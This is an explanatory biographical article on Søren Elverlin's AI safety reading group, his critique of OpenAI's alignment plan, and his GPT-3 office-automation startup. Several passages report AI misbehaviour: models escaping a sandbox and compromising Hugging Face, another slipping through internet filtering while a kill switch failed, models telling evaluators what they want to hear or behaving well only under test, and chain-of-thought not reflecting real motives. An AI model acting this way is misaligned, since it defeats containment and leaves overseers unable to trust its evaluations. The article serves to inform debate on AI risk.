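# Søren Elverlin and the AISafety.com reading group

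## Who Søren Elverlin is and how the reading group works

Søren Elverlin is a Danish software developer who has run an online reading group on AI safety since about 2016. He also leads AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. He publishes mostly on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about those risks takes place. His posts, comments and announcements are the main source of information about what he has done.

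According to *About us*, the directory's staff page, Elverlin read the Sequences in 2014 and then set out to check whether the risk from AI was real. The Sequences are a long series of essays on reasoning, and partly on AI, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Elverlin founded a Danish group, AI Safety Danmark, in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain a year later.

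He went to check a worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, though Elverlin and the researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how broadly to define the term. The worry is roughly that a superintelligence built without solving that problem may pursue its own aims and be too capable for anyone to stop. That would make it an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke.

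Elverlin's Danish events are small. A Copenhagen meetup group for readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, has organised conferences on AI risk in the suburb of Brøndby. The announcement for one of them, *Copenhagen ACX Risk from AI community conference* (2025), listed a vegan dinner and a half-hour presentation of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI*, the announcement for the next conference on 28 February 2026, lists Elverlin as the contact.

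A more ambitious event, the Danish AI Safety Conference, was planned for the same address on a Saturday in late August 2026. Its organisers billed it as Denmark's first national conference on catastrophic and existential risks from AI, building on three smaller gatherings. They planned talks on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and an afternoon on governance. There was room for 60 people, and 17 had signed up by June. Elverlin was probably involved, given the shared address and the reference to earlier gatherings, but the registration page doesn't list an organiser.

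### A session, step by step

The reading group has followed the same format for years. People arrive, chat and introduce themselves, and then the host, usually Elverlin, summarises a paper, essay or chapter. The group discusses the text, then whatever it leads to, and finally chooses what to read next. The summary took about 20 minutes when Elverlin wrote the group's listing on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) By autumn 2025 the summary took about half an hour.

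Early on, Elverlin published slides before each meeting and presented the article himself, so people could join without having read it. The summary goes up on YouTube after the meeting. The listing has no mention of the discussion being uploaded, so an outsider can learn a good deal about how Elverlin reads a text but much less about what the others thought of it.

Elverlin advertised the earliest dated session on LessWrong for Wednesday 1 February 2017. The reading was Kaj Sotala's "How Feasible is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?", and the group already listed past readings on a Danish site, airca.dk. Participants joined on Skype by adding Elverlin as a contact. The group later moved to Gathertown, an online meeting space, and from Wednesdays to Thursdays. The 2017 session, the summer sessions of 2019 and the Thursday sessions of 2025 all began at 8:45 p.m. Danish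 time.

The group began by meeting weekly, but its schedule has varied. In the LessWrong thread *AI Safety Reading Group*, Elverlin confirmed that it was still running, every two weeks, with a text by Christiano due on 8 July (the year must be 2021, when that text came out). By autumn 2025 his announcements again listed meetings every Thursday, and the group had reached *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*. That is about 36 sessions a year since 2016, consistent with a mix of weekly and fortnightly meetings. In spring 2026 the directory still listed the group, with fortnightly meetings, under *In-person AI safety communities*, although it meets online. Volunteers coordinate the meetings through the Discord server of Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds websites and other tools for the field.

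### What the group has read, and who came

The readings mix research, popular books and criticism. Besides Sotala's paper, the group has read:

- Stuart Armstrong's research agenda on how to combine a person's conflicting preferences into something an AI could act on, which Armstrong presented himself in August 2019;
- *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who came to answer questions about it in January 2020;
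- Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a piece of fiction about how things might go wrong;
- Nina Panickssery's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in session 327, and a chapter of the book itself a session later.

Session 264 took up OpenAI's plan for alignment, and another, on a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, led Elverlin to found a startup.

The volunteer group met over Skype but attracted notable guests. By August 2019 Elverlin could name Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Their views differed. Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky for years about whether a single AI could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and Drexler had proposed an alternative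 to the picture of AI that MIRI's arguments rest on.

The fullest surviving written account of a guest's answers comes from Drexler's session. It exists only because Drexler asked Elverlin not to put the recording on YouTube, so someone who had missed the session asked for a summary on LessWrong, and an attendee wrote one. Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, is that advanced AI will arrive as a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, with no single agent pursuing goals across all of them. Elverlin had gathered questions in advance, including one from an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that "tool" AIs, which only answer questions, will tend to give way to "agent" AIs, which act, because agents are more useful.

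By the attendee's account, the exchange did not go well. Elverlin treated the contrast between tools and agents as the contrast between distributed and centralised processing. Drexler denied that these were the same, but went on to discuss centralisation anyway. He gave it no particular significance, because in any system, even a single neural network, different tasks activate different processes, and each process can be regarded as a service. The attendee thought the two men had misunderstood each other and left Gwern's point unanswered. The complaint is fair, because Gwern had raised the question of whether a system will act on its own initiative, and knowing whether the system is one piece or many does not settle that.

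Another question concerned Drexler's optimism about progress without theoretical breakthroughs. He replied that a system good at counting leaves on a tree would not be good at steering a Mars rover, even if the same learning algorithm had produced both. The attendee could not find a clear argument for this. The position has since become harder to defend, because a single trained model can now handle a wide range of unrelated tasks.

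### The answer to James Fodor

In December 2018 James Fodor, posting as Fods12, published a five-part critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to introduce AI risk to general readers. The reading group spent two sessions on the critique. Elverlin then left Fodor a comment that linked to two recordings and said Elverlin had found it worthwhile to make a "paragraph-by-paragraph answer".

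Fodor opens with a reconstruction. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* he boils Bostrom's book down to four premises about AI:

1. Someone is likely to develop a superintelligence within decades or centuries.
2. Some superintelligent agent is then likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
3. It would probably use that advantage to take most of the resources in the reachable universe.
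4. It would probably put them to uses at odds with human values.

Three more premises, which Fodor takes largely from the effective altruism movement, lead from there to the conclusion that the movement should spend a large share of its money and talent on AI safety.

His main objection is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses and needs a different one at each step. The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The second is a single quantity, rather like IQ, that measures general mental effectiveness. The third is skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

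Bostrom's argument that an AI could improve itself explosively uses both senses of intelligence. He uses the first when he reasons that building AIs is a cognitive task, so an AI better than people at all cognitive tasks would be better at building AIs. But to get explosive growth he needs the second, a quantity *I* that grows at a rate proportional to its size. The equation is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and its solution is the exponential *I*(*t*) = *I*(0)e^(*kt*). Fodor argues that if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there is no *I* to put into the equation.

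Fodor finds the same shift in Bostrom's treatment of goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Fodor grants that this is plausible for a machine that only plans, but he finds it very hard to believe of one that can also do everything else people do with their minds, including weighing moral dilemmas and questioning its own desires. He sums up with a set of verdicts that he admits are vague and subjective.

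Fodor thinks Bostrom's argument fails because it needs an AI to improve quickly, gain "superpowers" such as hacking and persuasion, have absurd goals, and keep those goals, and no single meaning of "intelligence" supports all four. If intelligence means the whole range of human abilities, he thinks an AI would almost certainly have the superpowers, but he considers a quick takeoff and absurd goals very unlikely and expects the AI to revise its goals over time. If intelligence is a single quantity, he finds a quick takeoff plausible but not the full set of superpowers, and he leaves the questions about goals open. If it means only skill at prediction and planning, he thinks an AI could well have absurd goals and keep them but would probably lack most of the superpowers, and he cannot tell how fast it would improve.

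Elverlin answered Fodor aloud, and his replies to particular paragraphs are in the recordings. In his written comment, he said only that Fodor had raised "many interesting points", and he didn't specify how many of the five parts the two sessions covered. Other readers replied in writing, and their comments show where the argument is vulnerable.

One of them pointed out that growth does not require a single quantity. Let *x* be a list of abilities and *A* a table of how much each one speeds up the others. Then d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* also gives exponential growth if all the eigenvalues of *A* (the growth rates of its independent modes) are positive. In fact, one positive eigenvalue is enough for some mixture of abilities to grow exponentially from almost any starting point. Fodor replied that Bostrom had not made this argument, and that abilities might just as well hold one another back. Both points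 are true, but they replace a charge of logical confusion with a factual question about how abilities interact. Another reader used only the first sense, arguing that an AI better than people at every cognitive task is also better at the task of improving each ability. Fodor accepted that it would design AIs better than people do, and denied only that exponential growth follows.

He conceded even more on goals. When pressed, he allowed that a reflective AI might still end up with goals opposed to human values, though not ones as narrow as making paperclips. The fourth premise requires only that, so a machine with rich and thoughtful purposes that have no place for people would satisfy it just as well.

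The stronger part of Fodor's case is in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which covers the speed of takeoff, as did the Sotala paper the group read in 2017. He defines a fast takeoff as going from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or even hours, and argues that Bostrom's reasons for expecting one are circular. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that the gap between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds. Fodor answers that we can't infer from a short distance how long it takes to cross. A reader objected that any sensible measure of distance should be related to time, which seems right, but doesn't show that the crossing would take only days.

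Bostrom also proposes that an AI could leap ahead once someone gave it much more hardware. Fodor replies that developers with a promising system would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get, and that even a finished superintelligence would be slowed by the time it takes to run physical experiments and build factories. David Denkenberger, another commenter, thought a timetable of days was still realistic, because self-replicating machines that double every 100 seconds would go through 72 doublings in two hours. His argument assumes that the AI can design such machines without long trial and error, which Fodor disputes.

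Fodor accepts the first premise outright, and most of his objections about speed would not apply to an AI that took several years to outgrow human control.

### Chapter 4, with Petr

Seven years later, Elverlin announced that he and a critic he called Petr would open session 328 with a joint presentation. The session was to be a point-by-point discussion of chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Petr had written a substantial critique, and Elverlin wrote that the two had put "quite a bit of effort into trying to understand each other", though they disagreed about the conclusion. Petr is very probably Petr Kašpárek, who took part with Elverlin in a separate book club on the same book.

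*Book review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title literally, provided the builders use something close to current techniques under something like present conditions. Chapter 4 gives one of the main reasons, which is that training a system towards a goal does not make it want that goal. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection "trained" human beings to leave descendants, but it produced creatures who like sweet food and sex and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. People can understand what selection favoured and not care. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained to be helpful may likewise acquire drives that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. The difference stays invisible until the system is powerful enough to satisfy those drives in some other way, and by then it is too late to retrain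 it.

The chapter's argument depends most on the inference from evolution to machine learning. Natural selection worked without foresight or any inspection of the results, whereas developers choose the training data, test the model and retrain it when they dislike what they find. Defenders of the chapter can answer that tests only show behaviour, and that a system able to recognise a test can behave well until it ends. How far a reader accepts the chapter depends largely on whether they think developers can discover a model's goals before it matters.

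Elverlin's announcement gives neither Petr's objections nor his own replies. The book club's *Discussion notes If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* give a little more detail, but they read like automatic minutes and need some caution, since they include a participant's false claim that MIRI had closed down. According to the notes, Kašpárek began by finding alignment an interesting problem, but the longer he spent with the book, the more faults he found in its arguments. Elverlin came to think disaster slightly more likely, because the book's hostile reception, especially among effective altruists, persuaded him that communicating about AI safety is extremely difficult.

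He was less patient with absent critics than he had been with Petr. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, had suggested in his review that developers make superintelligences "exceedingly risk averse", so that they would prefer a safe, modest deal with people to a gamble on seizing power. According to the notes, Elverlin called this "incredibly stupid" and said that the field had rejected it 20 years before. The notes contain no argument for the rejection.

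Another participant, Ankur Pandey, raised a more general difficulty. If a story of catastrophe needs 20 steps, each plausible but uncertain, it may be too improbable to take seriously. The arithmetic supports him: 20 independent steps at 90 per cent each leave a chance of about 12 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, about one in a million. Elverlin replied that the practical course was to research the effects, whichever pathway led to them. His reply does not address the multiplication, but it hints at the better answer, which is that the chance of one detailed story is a poor guide to the chance of the outcome when many different stories lead to it. He had no objection to the book's presentation or proposals, and thought both the best available. For a sequel he suggested something more rigorous, perhaps more mathematical, like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

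## His critique of OpenAI's alignment plan

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a short account of how it hoped to solve the alignment problem. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, that shares human values and follows human intent. They did not expect to find a complete solution themselves. They wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and then hand most of the work over to it. The approach has three pillars:

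1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. OpenAI had made InstructGPT this way, and people preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger.
2. AI that helps people judge other AI. RLHF works only while people can tell good work from bad, which gets hard with, say, a large codebase. In one test, people found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments.
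3. AI that does alignment research, while people spend more and more of their time reviewing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach in OpenAI's plan but were glad that the company had published one. Their colleague Rob Bensinger set out their response in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022). They challenged the rival labs Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. They also asked readers to write down what they thought of OpenAI's plan before MIRI gave its view, to see whether others would find the flaws without MIRI's help.

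Elverlin took up the challenge in session 264 of the reading group and posted a summary of his presentation, *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, in January 2023. The title comes from George T. Doran's advice to managers that goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Elverlin found the plan deficient on all five criteria. He thought most of the faults would be difficult or impossible to fix, and expected the plan to fail.

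### The five tests

OpenAI described its goal as AI that is "value aligned" and can "follow human intent". Elverlin objected that nobody had defined those five words precisely enough to put them into computer code, or even agreed informally on what they mean. OpenAI did say that intent covered both explicit instructions and unstated wishes, such as truthfulness and safety, but it set aside the question of whose values an AI should follow. Asking for a definition in code seems too strict, because RLHF is meant for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't define one. The lack of informal agreement is the stronger objection, and the replies to his post supported it.

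He also saw no good way to measure alignment, and thought it an open question whether there could be one. OpenAI's figures recorded what people thought of a model's output, and OpenAI itself warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. A model that did so would score better as it became less honest. This is the most serious of the five objections, because without a measure nobody can tell whether the AI researcher in the third pillar can be trusted with the job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a version of this problem. The company's pre-release evaluations had missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused staff access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations.

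OpenAI expected alignment research to need only "narrower" AI systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, and thought these would be easier to align than general-purpose ones. Leike defended the idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), calling it "a more modest goal" than solving every alignment problem. Elverlin thought it implausible that an AI could be capable enough to do alignment research but too narrow to be dangerous. He wrote that people had called much easier problems "AGI-complete", and that research seemed to require general reasoning.

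The term "AGI-complete" borrows from computer science, where an efficient method for any one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all of them. AGI-complete tasks are supposed to be equally hard, so that a machine able to do one could do the others. When a reader asked for examples, Elverlin said he had not seen a rigorous treatment and offered a few that others had suggested, including full self-driving and optical object detection. The second is a poor example because software could already pick out objects in photographs and was not considered generally intelligent.

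He added that he would be surprised if writing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took less general intelligence than driving from New York to San Francisco. The reader wondered why, since writing a book looked like the narrower task. Elverlin answered with a bet that there would never be a period of more than three months in which AI could make a contribution to alignment research comparable to Bostrom's book but could not make the drive with no human help beyond things like filling the tank. He could imagine a very gifted, well-trained chimpanzee having a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the trip, but he said no chimpanzee could come up with anything like *Superintelligence*.

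Chimpanzees are a doubtful guide to which tasks are hard for language models. Evolution equipped animals to see and move, whereas language models learn mainly from text, so the order of difficulty may well be reversed. Nobody in the thread took the bet. It would be hard to settle because Elverlin didn't specify who would judge whether a contribution matched Bostrom's, or whether a drive would count if a person sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The bet is also a poor proxy for the comparison that matters to OpenAI's plan, which is between alignment research and dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems.

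Elverlin's fourth test was relevance. OpenAI accepted that unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity, but aligning one company's AI does not stop another company from building a lethal one. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build a lethal AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI proposes ending this period with a pivotal act, a single large action taken with the help of an advanced AI. In the discussion of the challenge, a MIRI employee advised the leading labs to look for the pivotal act that would be easiest to align an AI to carry out. According to Elverlin, OpenAI rejected pivotal acts. His impression was that OpenAI hoped aligned AI would become so much more useful than unaligned AI that nobody would in practice build the unaligned kind.

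*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), an earlier answer to the challenge, identifies the same gap. It lists six steps that the plan would need to get through and marks three as unaddressed, including ending the acute risk period. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had written about alignment research and never promised a plan for the whole world. Elverlin anticipated this and answered that OpenAI "chose the wrong subject to write about". He acknowledged that no one else could meet his standard either. The same MIRI employee wrote that the institute had no organisational plan for solving alignment.

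Finally, Elverlin asked when OpenAI would turn to the third pillar. He read the pillars as three overlapping phases, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. OpenAI had written only that it did not know when its models would be capable enough. It did not say what a model would have to demonstrate before OpenAI relied on it for alignment research. That was a reasonable thing to ask, although nobody could fairly expect a date for an invention of that kind.

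### Risks, resources and the launch of ChatGPT

The most serious of Elverlin's four other complaints was that the first two pillars bring humanity closer to extinction, and only success with the third would undo the damage. He suspected that OpenAI disagreed, but did not know why. OpenAI's general answer was that researchers learn what works by trying to align highly capable systems. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't address the chance that better-trained models also speed up AI as a whole. Leike had acknowledged a closely related danger in a March 2022 post, quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, where he called it plausible that a system very similar to his automated alignment researcher would speed up AI progress more than alignment.

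If alignment research has to stay ahead of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, a plan should specify how much effort goes into each. Elverlin found only scattered remarks about underinvestment in robustness and interpretability. He took the departure of key people from the alignment team as a sign that OpenAI was favouring capabilities. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* gives rough figures of 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

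His complaint about risk analysis is harder to dismiss because it starts from a limitation OpenAI itself admitted, that the least capable AI able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous. If so, the third pillar fails, yet OpenAI did not explain how it would find out or what it would do next. Another reader who took up the challenge suggested that OpenAI state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a system that would force it to change course if the predictions failed.

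Finally, OpenAI had promised to be transparent about how well its methods worked. Elverlin wrote that ChatGPT's launch did not seem to have gone as OpenAI expected, and that the company had not published an evaluation. A reader asked how he knew. The evidence in the thread was a remark by Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI had probably tried to take precautions but had nobody as creative at breaking things as the whole internet, which got around the restrictions in about a day.

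The reader called this very weak evidence, because the workarounds had done no known damage and had given OpenAI data with which to close many of the holes. ChatGPT marked some questions as illegitimate, answered them anyway and offered a feedback button, which looked to the reader like a deliberate way to collect such data. Elverlin conceded that his evidence was weak but thought the evidence for a deliberate strategy was weaker. He suggested that they disagreed because he was holding OpenAI to the standard of a company able to solve alignment. The reader replied that standards have nothing to do with whether a launch went as planned, and Elverlin agreed. His smaller point still holds, that OpenAI could have cleared the matter up and had not.

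### Alignment-washing and the word "alignment"

Elverlin also questioned OpenAI's motives. He thought, "weakly", that the plan was not meant to end the acute risk period. He suggested that OpenAI's alignment work might serve mainly as cover for the company, and proposed calling such safety work "alignment-washing", after greenwashing.

His public evidence was largely about how OpenAI used the word "alignment". OpenAI had described InstructGPT as far from fully aligned because it sometimes failed to follow simple instructions or gave toxic and biased answers. Elverlin considered the failure to follow instructions a lack of capability and denied that the toxic and biased answers were misalignment. He wrote that the goal of alignment is that "the AI does not kill everyone". He worried that OpenAI would broaden the word to cover problems on which it had a competitive advantage, and compared this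 to the "Embrace, Extend, Extinguish" strategy associated with Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

Christiano, who had worked on InstructGPT while at OpenAI, replied that the word "alignment" had never had such a narrow meaning. He first saw it in Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant matching an AI's aims to human values. In the earliest MIRI use he knew of, an aligned AI was one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". He had written about "AI control" until 2017, when Bensinger and others at MIRI suggested "alignment" as a synonym for what Bostrom called the control problem. Christiano used it to mean building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He was scathing about Yudkowsky's broader use of the word for everything needed to make advanced AI turn out well, because it invites people to argue about what the term covers when they actually disagree about which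 problems matter. For the narrower goal, he suggested the term "AI existential safety".

Elverlin answered that Bostrom had clearly been discussing existential risk, but he gave up the main claim. On reflection, he didn't believe "alignment" had ever referred only to existential risk, though he thought people on LessWrong usually used it that way. He acknowledged that he was now making a weaker claim, that *some* of what OpenAI called alignment was really capability.

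Christiano then said that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, while training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. Whether Elverlin was right about InstructGPT therefore depends on why it failed in a given case, which neither man examined. Toxic answers can be misalignment by Christiano's definition too, if the model could tell that its operators did not want them. Christiano told Elverlin that he could use the word however he liked, but that this was "a lame thing to get angry at labs about".

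A different commenter largely accepted the call for a more detailed plan but saw little evidence of alignment-washing, since a company sharing an unfinished plan would publish much the same document. OpenAI's rejection of pivotal acts might mean only that it was looking for another way out of the acute risk period. Elverlin repeated that the charge was very speculative. He said a substantial part of his evidence was a private, unfavourable judgement of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which he was uneasy about stating in public. He did so because he regretted having kept quiet about his very negative view of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier. Nobody else can check such a judgement, so the charge adds little to the case against the plan.

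### Automated research and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI has since supplied some of the dates that Elverlin found missing. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These deadlines are for what AI can do, and OpenAI set none for alignment. It wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

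The third pillar has at least become a practical matter. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that researchers had also changed what they delegated, which could explain part of the rise. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Staff still complained about the agents' research judgement.

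Open-ended work is harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Many questions in alignment research are also open-ended, with no quick way to check an answer.

Elverlin doubted whether an AI could be useful for research without being dangerous, and the evidence so far supports him. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its new models, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its own risk framework. OpenAI built Astra as a general-purpose model, so this does not rule out a safer, narrower research assistant. But the company is automating research with general systems, and the "narrower" AI of the 2022 plan has not arrived. Its September figures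 group research by activity, such as writing code or running experiments, and don't separate alignment from capability work, so Elverlin's question about which is ahead remains open.

Elverlin's most testable prediction was that OpenAI's chief executive would probably not agree to stop capability work if the alignment team asked. He imagined the team making this request after finding that one of the plan's basic assumptions was wrong. For example, people might be unable to evaluate research written to deceive them, or RLHF might have a fundamental flaw.

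OpenAI has since stopped some training twice. In July 2026 its models escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. On 20 September another model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

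These pauses suggest that OpenAI will sometimes give up valuable training time for safety. The company has also given its staff more power to interrupt a run. Under rules it published in August, the safety, security and research teams should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

But Elverlin had predicted that OpenAI would refuse to stop training if its researchers found that RLHF was fundamentally flawed. A break-in is different because the damage is visible, outsiders are watching, and engineers can restart training once they have fixed the vulnerability. A fundamental flaw in RLHF would have no such fix, so management would have to stop for an unknown length of time, on the word of its own researchers, while competitors carried on. OpenAI has not reported facing that choice.

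The restrictions also shifted capability work to other models more than they reduced it. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost, so the total barely changed.

The safety staff still do not make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leadership now sounds more willing to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI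 fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff a few days later, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

OpenAI's new procedures come closest to answering Elverlin's critique on risk analysis and on the conditions for moving from one phase to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that an aspiration and admitted that matching those industries' rigour would be hard. By November, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review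 before a model could move from research to use by staff and another before release.

But a safety case depends on good evidence, which again requires reliable measurement. Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, in which that reasoning did not always reflect the model's real motivations. Pachocki said OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise it.

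OpenAI now has a proposal for the acute risk period that does not involve a pivotal act. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they have not settled where the first threshold should be or how a lab would pass it. The scheme would also have to bind every developer able to build a dangerous AI, since a developer outside it could still do what Elverlin feared.

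## AISafety.com as a startup and then as a directory

When Elverlin published his critique of OpenAI's plan in January 2023, he had been working on his own alignment startup, AISafety.com, for more than a year. He closed it that April and described it a month later in *Retrospective* (2023). His main customer is anonymous, so he is the only source for most of the details.

In early 2021 he began to think that advanced AI might arrive sooner than he had assumed, and he prepared to leave a comfortable job in software. He didn't feel competent to do technical alignment research, so he set out to build his skills and find another way to contribute. The reading group then read Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models", which argues for doing alignment research on models that are already useful. That gave him the idea for a startup. Robert Miles, known for his YouTube videos on AI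 safety, joined him, along with Volkan Erdogan and Timothy Aris. They planned to use GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, to automate office work for companies and to get data for alignment research in return.

### What GPT-3 would not do

A reader of the retrospective asked why business data would help with alignment. Elverlin replied that he had suspected some of GPT-3's failures came from a general inability of large language models to reason strategically. If so, that would affect estimates of when such models would become dangerous, since an AI that cannot plan is unlikely to outmanoeuvre people. Some office procedures seemed to need thinking that was "kinda strategic if you squint", and GPT-3 consistently failed to carry them out as people did. The team hoped to find the limit by trying to automate both these procedures and simpler ones.

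His example is a customer who asks whether a product can arrive before a certain date. The employee works out that the company would narrowly miss the date, but also sees that the order could be very profitable. A person would depart from the standard procedure to win the order, but the team could not get GPT-3 to do the same.

The example has other possible explanations. GPT-3 may have missed the profit altogether, or it may have stuck to the procedure because that was its task. One model's failure also cannot show whether language models in general have the same limit. To test that, the team needed a stronger model of the same kind, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Experiments with it indicated that the effect probably came from GPT-3's limited capabilities, and Elverlin called his theory "now falsified". He gave no figures for these experiments, but one language model's success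 is enough to refute a claim about what language models in general cannot do.

Elverlin's startup had made much the same mistake that he accused OpenAI of making with InstructGPT. It was studying what he described as a "misalignment effect", which turned out to be a lack of capability.

### One customer

In November 2021 Elverlin put the chance of success at 20 per cent, and his colleagues agreed. He invested 420,000 Danish kroner, about $55,000 by his conversion, took no salary and paid the others modestly. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, contributed $50,000. The application to the fund gave a 60 per cent chance of failure, which implies a 40 per cent chance of success, twice his November estimate. He became more confident in spring 2022, so the application may date from then, or the two estimates may be based on different definitions of success.

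His confidence grew because a personal contact had helped him win a preliminary contract with a large company for $1,300 a month (equivalent to $15,600 a year). Elverlin built an Outlook plug-in to check several Word documents that didn't quite follow a standard format. Some requirements emerged late and the work overran, but the client was very satisfied. The contract produced none of the data the team wanted, but both sides saw it as a step towards a larger project.

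The larger project was software that would carry out office procedures in response to incoming emails. Several versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned with extra training for its task, would work in stages, with as much context as possible in their prompts. The first target was a shared mailbox, where the software would sort messages and assign tasks to department members. Early experiments suggested this would work. The surrounding software was harder, particularly Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and OAuth, a standard way of giving one program access to another. Elverlin tried hiring freelance consultants, with mixed results.

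The team was also shrinking. Miles's role became redundant once the startup had its first contract, and he left on good terms. Aris was offered a PhD place half a year later. Even when the team had four people, Elverlin had done a disproportionate share of the work. He later thought this should have worried him, because startup guides advise against founding a company alone.

### Why he closed it

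By mid-April 2023, after 18 months, Elverlin faced three obstacles:

1. The customer was not going to commit. Its business automation department wanted to place itself between the startup's software and the people using it. Elverlin objected and lost, then discovered that the department had started a competing project. The future users liked his solution, but the manager championing the purchase said he had no time to decide and stalled for a month. Elverlin concluded, correctly, that the company would choose its own project.
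2. Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. It was unlikely to offer as much customisation, but its competition would probably have left the startup with little profit.
3. The alignment data looked unpromising after the experiments with GPT-4.

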